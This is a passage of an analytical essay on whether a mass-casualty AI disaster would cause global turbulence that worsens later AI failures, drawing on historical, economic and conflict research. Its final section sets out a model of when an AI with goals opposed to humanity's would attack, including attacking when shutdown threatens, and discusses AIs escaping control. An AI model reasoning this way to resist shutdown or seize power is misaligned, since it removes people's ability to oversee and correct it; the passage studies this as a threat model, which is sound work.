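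Raising California's threshold to ten million deaths would be a poor remedy because it would lose the early warnings. It would be better to keep the low threshold for reports and require each risk assessment to give separate estimates for, say, 50, 10,000 and ten million deaths. Companies would find the last estimate very difficult, and it might be little more than a guess. But even a confident estimate for 50 casualties can't replace it, because P(C), the probability of the first disaster in the escalation argument, concerns ten million deaths.

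## What global turbulence is and what causes it

Sotala took the idea of turbulence from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues. They assume, without trying to show it, that AI far more capable than people will arrive this century and transform the economy much faster than earlier technologies did. They ask what governments should aim for if this happens, and one of their answers is to keep turbulence low.

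### How fast change strains institutions

Institutions need time to respond to change. A legislature may take a year to pass a complicated law, and Bostrom and colleagues note that international norms and policies typically take years or decades to devise and put into practice. When technology changes conditions faster than that, existing agreements may weaken. A treaty that limits missiles, for example, becomes much less useful once a new weapon can do the same job. Long-range planning also becomes harder, because nobody knows what conditions to plan for. People then miss out on gains from cooperation.

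Within a country, lawmakers may rush through a bad law, or write a good one that technology has overtaken by the time it takes effect. Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely, because careful consultation takes time. Bostrom and his co-authors want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and to impose worldwide rules much faster than countries now negotiate treaties. Alternatively, they suggest slowing the technology down enough for ordinary procedures to work.

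They think the danger may be even greater between countries, where institutions are weaker and people share less culture. The losses could be temporary, such as a few years of lower welfare, but the escalation argument concerns only losses that make a bad long-term outcome more likely.

The paper's goal of "non-turbulence" allows rapid change, as long as political systems keep order and adapt. So turbulence depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast institutions can respond.

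### Destruction as a second cause

Sotala applied the term to the aftermath of a disaster that kills at least ten million people. An example with invented numbers shows how such a disaster differs from fast technological change as a cause of turbulence. Suppose ten problems a year need a new law or agreement and institutions can settle up to twelve, so no backlog forms. If technology advances ten times as fast and creates a hundred problems a year, the backlog grows by 88 a year. If technology continues at its original pace but a disaster cuts the number institutions can settle to six, the backlog grows by four a year.

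In general, if a is the number of new problems each year and s is the number that institutions can settle, the yearly growth of the backlog is

a − s, whenever a is larger than s.

Fast technological change raises a, the rate at which new problems arise. A disaster also raises a, because refugees and shortages need attention. It lowers s, the rate at which the government solves problems, because officials die and budgets go to relief. The model's main weakness is that it treats all problems as equally important. A government with a long backlog could still do well if it dealt with the dangerous problems first.

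Fast change can cause turbulence without killing anyone, so the second step of Sotala's argument can happen without the first. How much risk an AI disaster adds therefore depends on how turbulent the world already was. The disaster might be the main source of strain in a calm world. If institutions had already fallen far behind the pace of change, it might make little difference, or it might break those that were barely coping.

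Turbulence could also help cause the first disaster, for instance if regulators fell too far behind to notice a dangerous system. A world that had one AI disaster would then be more likely to have a second, partly because the same turbulence contributed to both. That part of the increased likelihood is not escalation, since preventing the first disaster would have left the turbulence in place.

### Concentration and permutation

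Bostrom and colleagues also distinguish two ways turbulence can change who holds wealth and power. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one person, organization or country owns and controls everything. Permutation means that future wealth and influence depend less on present wealth and influence. At the extreme, knowing who is rich today would not help predict who will be rich later, or the order might even reverse.

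Suppose four countries hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's power. If their shares become 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%, power becomes much more concentrated but the ranking stays the same. If their shares instead become 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, power is as concentrated as before but the ranking is reversed.

The paper claims that extreme versions of both effects are more likely in an AI revolution than in ordinary times, though it doesn't predict either. It describes three ways AI could concentrate wealth or power. Income from capital is distributed less equally than wages, so inequality would rise if AI replaced workers and more income went to the owners of capital. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated policing and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or even of other elites. Permutation is more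 likely to come from unpredictable technical change, which can make some companies and skills suddenly valuable and others worthless.

Investors can partly protect themselves by spreading their money widely. But some assets are not for sale, and a country committed to one industry can't easily hedge against that industry's decline. Someone who bets everything on the right technology could also overtake even a perfectly diversified rival.

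Permutation seems the more direct threat to international agreements. A country that expects to decline has a reason to act while it is still strong, and one that expects to rise has a reason to wait for better terms. Concentration might make coordination easier, since fewer parties would have to agree. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could stabilize the world if cooperation were about to fail disastrously. But low turbulence doesn't guarantee a good future, since a permanent world dictatorship might be extremely calm.

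### Recession, unrest and collapse

A recession (a fall in economic output) or unrest (protests, strikes or riots) can happen while governments keep their agreements and plan years ahead. Civilizational collapse is much more severe than turbulence. A risk factor need not involve disorder, since a cheap recipe for a deadly virus would be one even in an orderly world.

The financial crisis of 2008 shows that a severe recession can involve only a few months of turbulence, mostly in finance. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue plan, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. Within two weeks, the Treasury had switched its plan from buying bad mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. This looks much like the rushed lawmaking that Bostrom and his co-authors describe. But major central banks cut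 interest rates together in October, and in November the leaders of the G20 countries pledged not to raise new trade barriers for a year. US unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009, after the worst of the panic was over.

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 fits the definition much better, at least within the former Soviet territory. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out savings and made planning almost impossible. The Soviet government had signed a major nuclear arms treaty, START I, only five months before it ceased to exist, and its collapse left its long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. The treaty did not take effect until December 1994. Wealth became more concentrated and changed hands, as a few businessmen gained control of much of Russian industry while many professionals lost their savings and status.

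The breakup of the Soviet Union was not civilizational collapse, because the new states went on governing and most of the world was little affected. For the same reason, it was not fully global turbulence. No disaster on the scale of ten million deaths set it off. Death rates in Russia rose sharply afterwards, so in this case turbulence came before many of the deaths. It is also unclear whether existential risk rose. Poorly guarded nuclear material was a new danger, but the end of the Cold War made an all-out nuclear war much less likely for a time. This is a good reason to require separate evidence for the third step of Sotala's argument, from turbulence to a worse AI failure.

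### Signs of turbulence

Neither Bostrom and his co-authors nor Sotala explains how to measure turbulence. The signs in the table are this report's own suggestions, and nobody has tested them.

| What happens | Possible sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements fray | More countries leave treaties or stop meeting their obligations | Some treaties are out of date and ought to end |
| Planning shortens | Lenders and companies refuse ten-year commitments they used to make | High interest rates can have the same effect |
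| Governments rush laws | Legislatures use emergency procedures more often and soon rewrite the results | Quick corrections may show that institutions are adapting |
| Rules come late | The gap grows between wide use of a technology and the first rules for it | Some technologies need no new rules |
| Coordination fails | International meetings end without decisions more often | One bitter dispute could block many meetings |
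| Wealth and power shift | The ranking of the largest economies or companies changes unusually fast | Better companies may simply be replacing worse ones |

Any one of these signs would be weak evidence of global turbulence, but several together, lasting a year or more in most major regions, would be fairly strong evidence. Unemployment is not in the table because it measures hardship, not how well institutions are handling it.

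Researchers would need to start collecting these figures before a disaster to have a baseline, as with excess deaths. If treaties were already failing at a growing rate, some of the failures after the disaster would have happened anyway.

### How AI could cause turbulence through the economy

Allan Dafoe, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the 2016 paper, later grouped "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism" as one cluster of AI risks. Dafoe explains in *AI Governance* that AI could reduce workers' share of income and so weaken the relative equality on which democracy depends. AI-filtered communication could make people more polarized and easier to manipulate. Such shocks might destabilize society and bring radical movements to power, as earlier technological revolutions did. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could then make a dictatorship very hard to remove, so turbulence might end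 in permanent tyranny.

Expected losses can also cause trouble before they happen. Workers and companies that fear losing out may resist a technology, and Dafoe says the results range from minor regulations to revolutions. Countries that expect to fall behind may become aggressive. Insuring people against such losses is hard because it is difficult to predict who will suffer them. New technology has helped workers and liberal institutions over the past two centuries, but Dafoe argues that this may have been because the technology depended on them, and AI might not.

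*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) focuses more on speed. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the paper estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as humans, research as a whole would speed up enormously.

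To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

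The danger comes from some things speeding up while others, such as human thought and official timetables, do not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speedup to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also mention that a key US meeting on approving the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

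In the backlog model, their scenario increases *a* roughly tenfold. AI could also increase *s* by helping officials draft laws, negotiate or predict the effects of a policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help significantly, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall.

Change might overwhelm institutions even at a more manageable pace. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that people can keep track of events but often fail to adapt. Bales worries that harms such as lower wages, disinformation and concentrated power will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For example, automation might create an urgent need for new welfare laws while disinformation made it harder for voters to agree on any.

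### How quickly inventions reach the economy

Turbulence depends on how fast people adopt AI as well as how fast it improves, because a discovery that nobody uses puts little strain on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from research to widespread use into four stages: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

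Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics. Large gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. Generative AI looked somewhat similar in August 2024, when 40% of US adults used it but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

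AI has improved very quickly since then, but this doesn't refute their view. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The best test is what happens in workplaces, where the evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

The United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). They attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Irwin and Brown caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

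The overall job figures are hard to interpret. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. One economist still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", because most people who wanted work already had it. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the year. But the labour force also shrank by about a million, so the number of people in work barely changed. An ageing population and lower immigration explain at least some of the fall in the labour force.

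These figures fit slow adoption better than sudden upheaval, although they cover only one country. They also show how economic harm from AI could be easy to miss, since someone who never gets a first job doesn't appear in layoff statistics and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. This is an example of Dafoe's point about losses that are hard to identify. The figures don't test MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction, which is about the period after AI can replace human researchers.

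Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also list job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline among its likely effects. They mainly recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes protecting a free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems. For example, new curbs on trading followed a sudden stock market crash in 2010, to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. In the backlog model, resilience raises s, which would help whether the strain came from rapid change or from a disaster.

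Slow adoption answers the first cause of turbulence much better than the second. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital might take ten years to reorganize around AI, but a terrorist group would not need to wait for it. To deal with such attackers, Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on resilience, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cyber defences for hospitals and power grids.

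They admit that governments have neglected this work, and blame the US federal government's many veto points and cumbersome procedures. This is a serious problem for their position, because the slowness that protects a country from sudden transformation could also leave it unprepared for an attack and delay its recovery.

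## Whether large disasters weaken or strengthen cooperation

People often pull together after a disaster, so step 2 of the escalation argument, that mass destruction produces global turbulence, is not obvious. During the Cold War, the US government wanted to know how Americans would behave after a nuclear attack, and studied natural disasters as the nearest substitute. Researchers did some 16,000 interviews about 144 disasters. According to Science Norway's *Natural disasters ease conflicts*, they found that people acted rationally and kindly rather than becoming lawless.

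Cooperation between neighbours after a disaster is encouraging, but turbulence mostly concerns institutions and agreements. People in a town can share food while their government collapses or goes to war. Most of the research covers what individuals feel and do, and some covers civil wars. Very little covers relations between countries, which matter most for the argument about escalation.

### Trust between strangers

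Nobody surveyed trust in 1918, so Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, in *Epidemics and Trust*, studied the effects of that year's influenza through the descendants of emigrants. They used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for decades whether most people can be trusted. Parents pass on some of their trust to their children, so the answers of Americans with Italian ancestors, for example, hold a trace of how trusting Italians were when those ancestors left. For 18 countries of origin, the researchers compared people whose ancestors emigrated before 1918 with people whose ancestors emigrated later. In simplified form, their model is

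inherited trust = country effect + period effect + β × (flu deaths per 1,000 people) × (1 after 1918, 0 before) + other factors.

Each extra death per 1,000 people in the 1918 flu pandemic was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the estimated share of people who trust others. In countries that stayed neutral in the First World War, the fall was 2.2 points, perhaps because no wartime censors hid how bad the pandemic was.

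The result rests on only 36 data points (18 countries in two periods), and emigrants may differ from the people who stayed behind. The researchers also had to use each respondent's year of birth to infer when the family emigrated, although allowing for errors in those dates made little difference. More fundamentally, the method compares badly hit countries with less badly hit ones, so it would miss any change in trust that the pandemic caused equally everywhere, because the period effect would absorb it.

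Even taken at face value, the estimate doesn't suggest that ten million deaths would transform the world. Spread evenly over today's population, they come to about 1.2 deaths per 1,000 people, which would lower trust by about 1.7 points. If they all happened in one country of 80 million, the rate would be 125 per 1,000, and the predicted fall would be 175 points on a 100-point scale. That is impossible, so the estimate is of little use for losses that concentrated.

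Findings on how COVID-19 affected social trust vary widely. Choi and Shim (2025), in *The disproportionate toll of the COVID-19 pandemic on social trust*, compared surveys from 94 countries in 2018 and 2020. Trust in neighbours fell by 6 percentage points on average and 17 points in low-income countries. With one survey before the pandemic and one early in it, they could not easily separate the pandemic's effects from those of other changes in those two years. They also cite studies that found declines in Germany and the United Kingdom but a rise in South Korea. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic*, another survey, found that average trust after weighting was only 0.04 points lower than expected on a ten-point scale, well within the margin of error.

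### Trust in governments

Trust in governments often rises at the start of a crisis, which political scientists call a "rally-around-the-flag effect". The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust* (2025) describes a panel study of 7,008 people in Germany. Their average political trust, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.37 to 2.55 in the first year of the pandemic, then dropped in the second. Gundula Zoch, who led the project, says a reversal becomes more likely the longer a crisis lasts and the heavier its burdens become. *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, a review of many such studies, describes a similar pattern, in which a period of unusual togetherness had ended by late 2020 and cohesion was back to normal or worse.

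Trust in government and trust in other people can also move in opposite directions. Aassve, Capezzone and colleagues (2024), in *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis*, surveyed just under a thousand Americans three times in 2020. By the third survey, trust in the federal government had fallen by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while trust in other people had risen slightly and then levelled off. In an experiment, Trump voters who read negative information about the country's handling of the pandemic trusted the government less and strangers marginally more. The researchers think people who felt let down by institutions looked to each other for help. If so, the kindness that disaster researchers recorded may partly be a response to failing institutions, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence against turbulence.

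When political trust falls, cooperation does not fall as much. Many people who distrusted their government still got vaccinated against COVID-19, and *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found only small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as vaccine uptake.

Elections are a more objective measure than surveys. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014, a period with 103 financial crises. From 1919 on, far-right parties averaged about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. A model that controls for economic growth and inflation estimates a smaller rise, about 30% of the pre-crisis level. The far left made no comparable gain. After crises since 1950, the governing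 parties' share of the vote was 4.4 percentage points lower than usual, and parliaments had about one extra party. In the data since 1919, the number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations more than doubled after a crisis, from about 1.2 a year to just under three. Most of the political effects faded within ten years.

Funke and colleagues then looked at recessions that were just as deep but involved no banking crisis. In such recessions since 1950, voters tended to rally behind the government. Its vote share was about 9% higher in the third year, though the gain had disappeared by the fifth, and protests hardly increased. One explanation they offer is that voters see an oil shock or a natural catastrophe as "excusable" and a banking crisis as the result of policy failure and favouritism. Bank bailouts are also unpopular, and disputes between debtors and creditors may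 be especially bitter.

Deep non-financial recessions and financial crises differ less in their effects on the far-right vote than in their effects on protests. Funke and colleagues estimate that the post-war far-right vote is up by about 29% five years after a deep non-financial recession, compared with 36% after a financial crisis. The 29% estimate has a standard error of 25 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. They also had to leave out the years of the two world wars. Their study is therefore very informative about how an AI-caused banking collapse might affect politics, but much less so about the effects of mass death.

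### Civil wars after natural disasters

Nel and Righarts (2008), in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, examined 187 political units from 1950 to 2000 and found that natural disasters significantly raised the risk of violent civil conflict. *Disasters may lead to civil war* (Disaster Prevention and Management, 2009) reports that a unit that had one natural disaster was 30% more likely to have a conflict than a unit that had none. The figure was 50% for sudden disasters, such as earthquakes, and about 18% for slow ones. These increases are relative, so a 30% increase would raise a 2% annual chance of civil conflict to 2.6%.

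Slettebak (2012), in *Don't Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict*, added storms, floods, droughts and similar disasters to an established model of civil war, using worldwide data from 1950 on, and found that countries hit by them had a lower risk of civil war. Slettebak suggested to Science Norway that, besides solidarity among the victims, the reason may be that fighting in the chaos after a disaster is too burdensome. Bergholt and Lujala (2012), in *Climate-Related Natural Disasters, Economic Growth, and Armed Civil Conflict*, found that such disasters reduced economic growth but did not make armed conflict more likely.

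Differences in the samples explain some of the disagreement. Nel and Righarts included earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and epidemics, while the two later studies covered only climate-related disasters. Nel and Righarts also found the effect specifically in low- and middle-income countries with marked inequality, slow growth and political systems that mix democracy and autocracy, and such countries are prone to civil war even without a disaster.

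Omelicheva (2011), in *Natural Disasters*, tested whether disasters themselves add much to the risk of political instability by comparing countries that became unstable with randomly chosen countries that stayed stable in the same years. The effect of disasters weakened or disappeared after the model accounted for each country's political regime. Omelicheva concludes that disasters set off instability only in states already prone to it.

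The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed 227,898 people, was followed by different outcomes in two existing civil conflicts. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, it helped bring about a peace agreement between the government and separatist rebels. In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over how to share foreign aid, and the war resumed.

A disaster's effect on the balance of power may matter more than how much people suffer. In *Rise or Recede?* (2023), Ide studied 21 armed conflicts that were already under way when a major climate-related disaster struck. Six escalated, seven eased and eight did not change. Fighting tended to intensify when the disaster shifted relative power and one side, usually the rebels, stepped up its efforts. It eased when the disaster weakened at least one side and the other couldn't take advantage. *Multi-method evidence for when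 and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (2020) likewise attributes new conflicts mainly to better opportunities for armed groups rather than to worse grievances.

That study also found that in countries with large populations, excluded ethnic groups and low human development, almost a third of new conflicts between 1980 and 2016 began within seven days of a disaster. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because large, poor countries have many disasters. If a country had ten a year at random, about 17% of days would fall within a week of one. The observed share is well above that, but it doesn't mean that disasters caused a third of the conflicts.

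Disasters seem to worsen conflict in some fragile states and have little effect, or even a calming one, elsewhere. This is weak support for the idea that a disaster would cause *global* turbulence, since the countries that build advanced AI are mostly not fragile.

### Cooperation between countries during COVID-19

COVID-19 is the only disaster this century that has clearly killed more than ten million people in a few years, so it is the nearest thing to a direct test. Governments cooperated on some things and failed badly on others. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and within a year a vaccine developed by an American and a German company was in use. In April 2020, the G20 countries agreed to suspend debt payments by the poorest countries.

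Sharing the vaccines went much worse. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing them, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought up most of the early supply. India, home to COVAX's main supplier, halted exports in spring 2021 when its own cases surged. Coordination failed because each government, understandably, put its own population first when doses were scarce.

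The longer-term record is mixed too. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025, but they left one of the hardest questions, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex. By the time they adopted it, the United States had announced that it was leaving the organization. The pandemic is not to blame for all of this, since relations between the United States and China were already deteriorating before 2020.

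COVID-19 killed about twice the threshold number of people and strained international cooperation for several years without breaking it. Anyone who thinks that ten million deaths would reliably cause global turbulence has to explain why the pandemic did not cause more of it.

### Two world wars, two different orders

After the First World War, much of Europe and the Middle East fit the description of turbulence. The German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires had collapsed, and fighting continued in Russia, Poland and Turkey. The League of Nations began work in 1920 without the United States, whose Senate had refused to ratify the peace treaty. In 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region over unpaid reparations, and hyperinflation destroyed German savings.

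Domestic politics was also unusually fragile in the interwar years. Funke and colleagues found that far-right parties gained votes in that period after recessions of every kind, not just after financial crises. Five years on, their vote was up by about 38% after a financial crisis, 26% after other deep recessions and 22% after ordinary ones. The differences are not statistically significant. Germany and Italy account for part of the pattern.

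But it is hard to know how much of this the war caused. In the 1920s, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and Germany joined the League. The Nazis won under 3% of the vote in 1928, ten years after the armistice, but 18.3% in 1930 and more than 30% in both elections of 1932, during the Great Depression. The war had left debts and reparations that made the Depression worse, so it was probably one cause among several. A single disaster may do less damage than one followed by a second shock before institutions have recovered.

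The Second World War killed several times as many people as the First, yet the international order that followed was in many ways more stable, which suggests that turbulence does not simply increase with the number of dead. Delegates from 44 countries designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in July 1944. Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, while the war against Japan continued. From 1948, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild, and in 1951 France and West Germany agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority.

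The same war produced nuclear weapons. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the 1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

The nuclear arms race is a difficult case for the escalation argument. It was probably the largest increase in existential risk up to that time, yet the governments that ran it were capable, well funded and able to plan decades ahead. They were bitter rivals, but their institutions were not falling behind events in the way that turbulence implies. A catastrophe might therefore raise existential risk with little turbulence, by speeding up a dangerous technology or hardening a rivalry.

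### Why some disasters unite people and others divide them

Having an enemy to blame can strengthen cooperation among some countries while weakening it with others. The threat from Germany and Japan held together an alliance of countries that distrusted each other, and the alliance fell apart soon after the enemy was defeated. Fear of the Soviet Union then helped unite western Europe and the United States while it divided them from the East. When people blame their own government, a disaster can break up a country. In November 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in East Pakistan. Many survivors were furious at the slow response of the government, which was based in West Pakistan, and a party demanding autonomy for the East won a national election the next month. Civil war began in March 1971, and by the end of the year East Pakistan had become independent as Bangladesh. The demand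 for autonomy was much older than the cyclone, so this is also an example of a disaster affecting an existing conflict.

The best-supported factor in whether a disaster weakens or strengthens cooperation is whether governments still work. This factor appears throughout Omelicheva's results, and Aassve and colleagues explain the loss of trust after the 1918 influenza mainly by the failure of health care and other institutions. They contrast that loss with research on Ebola, in which effective public intervention may have increased trust in the authorities. In Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu*, Alfani suggests that a strong response to COVID-19 could similarly have led to greater unity, but calls this scenario "highly hypothetical". The aftermaths of the world wars also fit this pattern. In 1918, whole states disappeared, often without an effective replacement, whereas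 after 1945 the occupying armies governed Germany and Japan until new governments could take over.

How long a disaster lasts affects public opinion, as the German panel shows, but it explains little about how the world wars affected cooperation. The Second World War lasted longer than the First and led to more cooperation.

Shared losses seem to strengthen cooperation within a country, but the evidence on cooperation between countries is mixed. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and the United States about 400,000. These unequal losses left the United States rich enough to pay for rebuilding other countries, but they also left the Soviet leadership determined never to be so exposed again. Ide's finding about shifts in power suggests that very unequal losses are dangerous when the stronger side can exploit them, though the post-war United States mostly chose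 to offer loans and aid instead.

### How far the evidence supports step 2

Most of the shocks in these studies were national and far smaller than a disaster that kills ten million people. That is about 44 times the toll of the 2004 tsunami, and a response that works at the smaller scale could fail completely at the larger one, partly because outside help could run short. After the tsunami, undamaged countries could send food, money and doctors, but a worldwide disaster might leave few countries with anything to spare.

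The disasters above the threshold are too few to make up for this. With four factors and a handful of cases, almost any explanation can be made to fit, including the one above. The two world wars also differed in who won, what the winners had learned from the previous peace and which weapons existed at the end. AI caused none of these disasters, so nobody has seen how people would divide the blame among a machine, its developer and the country that allowed it.

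Step 2 is weakly supported if it means that any catastrophe with ten million deaths produces global turbulence, and COVID-19 counts against it. It is much more plausible for some kinds of disaster. A war between major powers, or an attack that one power blamed on another, would damage the relations that agreements depend on, and I would believe this even without the civil war studies.

A banking collapse would probably make rich democracies harder to govern for five to ten years. A long pandemic would do the most damage where governments were already weak. The evidence suggests that cooperation increases temporarily after a short disaster with no obvious culprit, in countries whose governments still work.

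An AI catastrophe would rarely belong to that last group. People would have built the system that caused it and decided to release it, so voters and foreign governments would be unlikely to excuse it. Turbulence would therefore be more likely than after an earthquake with the same death toll, though any estimate of how much more likely would be a guess.

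## How turbulence could make a later AI failure worse

According to step 3 of the escalation argument, an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people and leaves governments overstretched makes a later AI project more likely to fail, and to fail worse. In step 4, this later failure is existential. Sotala doesn't explain how strained institutions would lead to a worse AI failure, but the chapter's discussions of competition, desperate decisions and the timing of an attack supply most of the explanation.

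### From strained institutions to a riskier AI project

A company that is ahead of its rivals can delay a model for safety testing and still stay in front, but leads are already short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A disaster that wrecked some of a company's data centres could shorten its lead further. For example, a company willing to use up to half of its lead for safety testing could test for four and a half months if it were nine months ahead, but for only one month if the disaster cut its lead to two.

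Rivals could agree to test for longer, but each will keep to the agreement only while it expects the others to. When such agreements break down, the likely result is what Sotala calls a race to the bottom, in which companies or states compete by giving AI systems more autonomy and humans less control. The danger of large losses doesn't always prevent this. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, yet financial companies went on trusting automated systems with enormous sums.

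A disaster could also delay the next generation of AI by years if it destroyed chip factories or power stations, which would give safety researchers more time. Racing is therefore a bigger worry after a disaster that leaves the AI industry mostly intact but ruins relations between the countries that host it. One example would be a pandemic that one of them blamed on another.

Regulators can discourage dangerous shortcuts only if they are likely to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a safety test is worth $1 billion to a company and the fine is $3 billion. If regulators catch 80% of offenders, the expected fine is $2.4 billion, so skipping the test is unprofitable. If they lose staff and catch only 20%, the expected fine falls to $600 million and skipping the test becomes profitable, even though the law hasn't changed. The US Food and Drug Administration had a similar loss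 of capacity in March 2020, when it postponed most foreign inspections of drug factories because of COVID-19.

Governments may also knowingly accept more risk in an emergency, and they are often right to. Regulators authorized COVID-19 vaccines with only a few months of follow-up data, and the vaccines saved millions of lives. But in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when the vaccine was linked to a rare form of paralysis.

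The decision to use a risky AI system is more dangerous when the people who make it don't bear most of the risk. Sotala cites an argument by the economist James Miller that someone close to death, for instance because they were losing a war, might release an AI they knew might be dangerous. For example, a government might have a 10% chance of surviving a war, and an untested AI system might raise that to 60% but add a 10% chance of a global catastrophe. A government that cared mainly about its own survival would use the system, and everyone else would face the 10% risk for little or no gain.

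Finally, a second attack could do more harm because the first had weakened the defences. Suppose a pathogen would spread from each infected person to three others without intervention. If health services can prevent 70% of infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If the first disaster has killed doctors and emptied stockpiles, so that they can prevent only 50%, each case leads to 1.5 new ones and, in the standard simple model of epidemics, about 58% of the population is eventually infected. In this example, a moderate loss of capacity turns a failed attack into a global one. A first disaster could also strengthen defences, since a country that has just been through a pandemic may have better laboratories and faster vaccine production than before.

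More AI projects in places with weaker supervision would add to these risks. Sotala points out that defenders have to succeed every time, because an attacker needs only one success. If each of ten AI systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping control in a year, the chance that at least one escapes is about 10%. With fifty such systems, it is about 39%.

### When an AI would attack

So far, turbulence has made people more careless or less able to defend themselves. It might also change when an AI with goals opposed to humanity's would find an attack worthwhile. Sotala uses a simplified model from Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. An AI that chooses rationally will attack if

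P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

P is the AI's own estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed. Each U is a utility, a number for how well an outcome serves the AI's goals. The left side is the average result of attacking and the right side is the result of continuing to cooperate with people. Solving for P gives the lowest probability of success at which an attack is worthwhile:

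P* = [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attack 0, and cooperation 60. The AI then attacks only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. The table, again with invented numbers, shows what happens as the AI's situation gets worse.

| The AI's situation | U(cooperation) | U(failure) | Attacks if P is above |
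|---|---|---|---|
| No threat from people or rival AIs | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| A 50% chance that people shut it down even if it cooperates | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Also a 50% chance that a rival AI seizes power first | 15 | 0 | 15% |
| Also little retaliation, so a failed attack still leaves it something | 15 | 10 | about 6% |

The AI in the last row would attack even if its odds of success were about one in eighteen, although it has the same goals as the AI in the first row. Turbulence could produce each of these changes. Frightened governments might shut down AI systems indiscriminately, rival developers might multiply, and overworked security services might fail to track down an escaped AI. Sotala adds that a weaker AI might expect to be ignored when stronger ones are already attacking.

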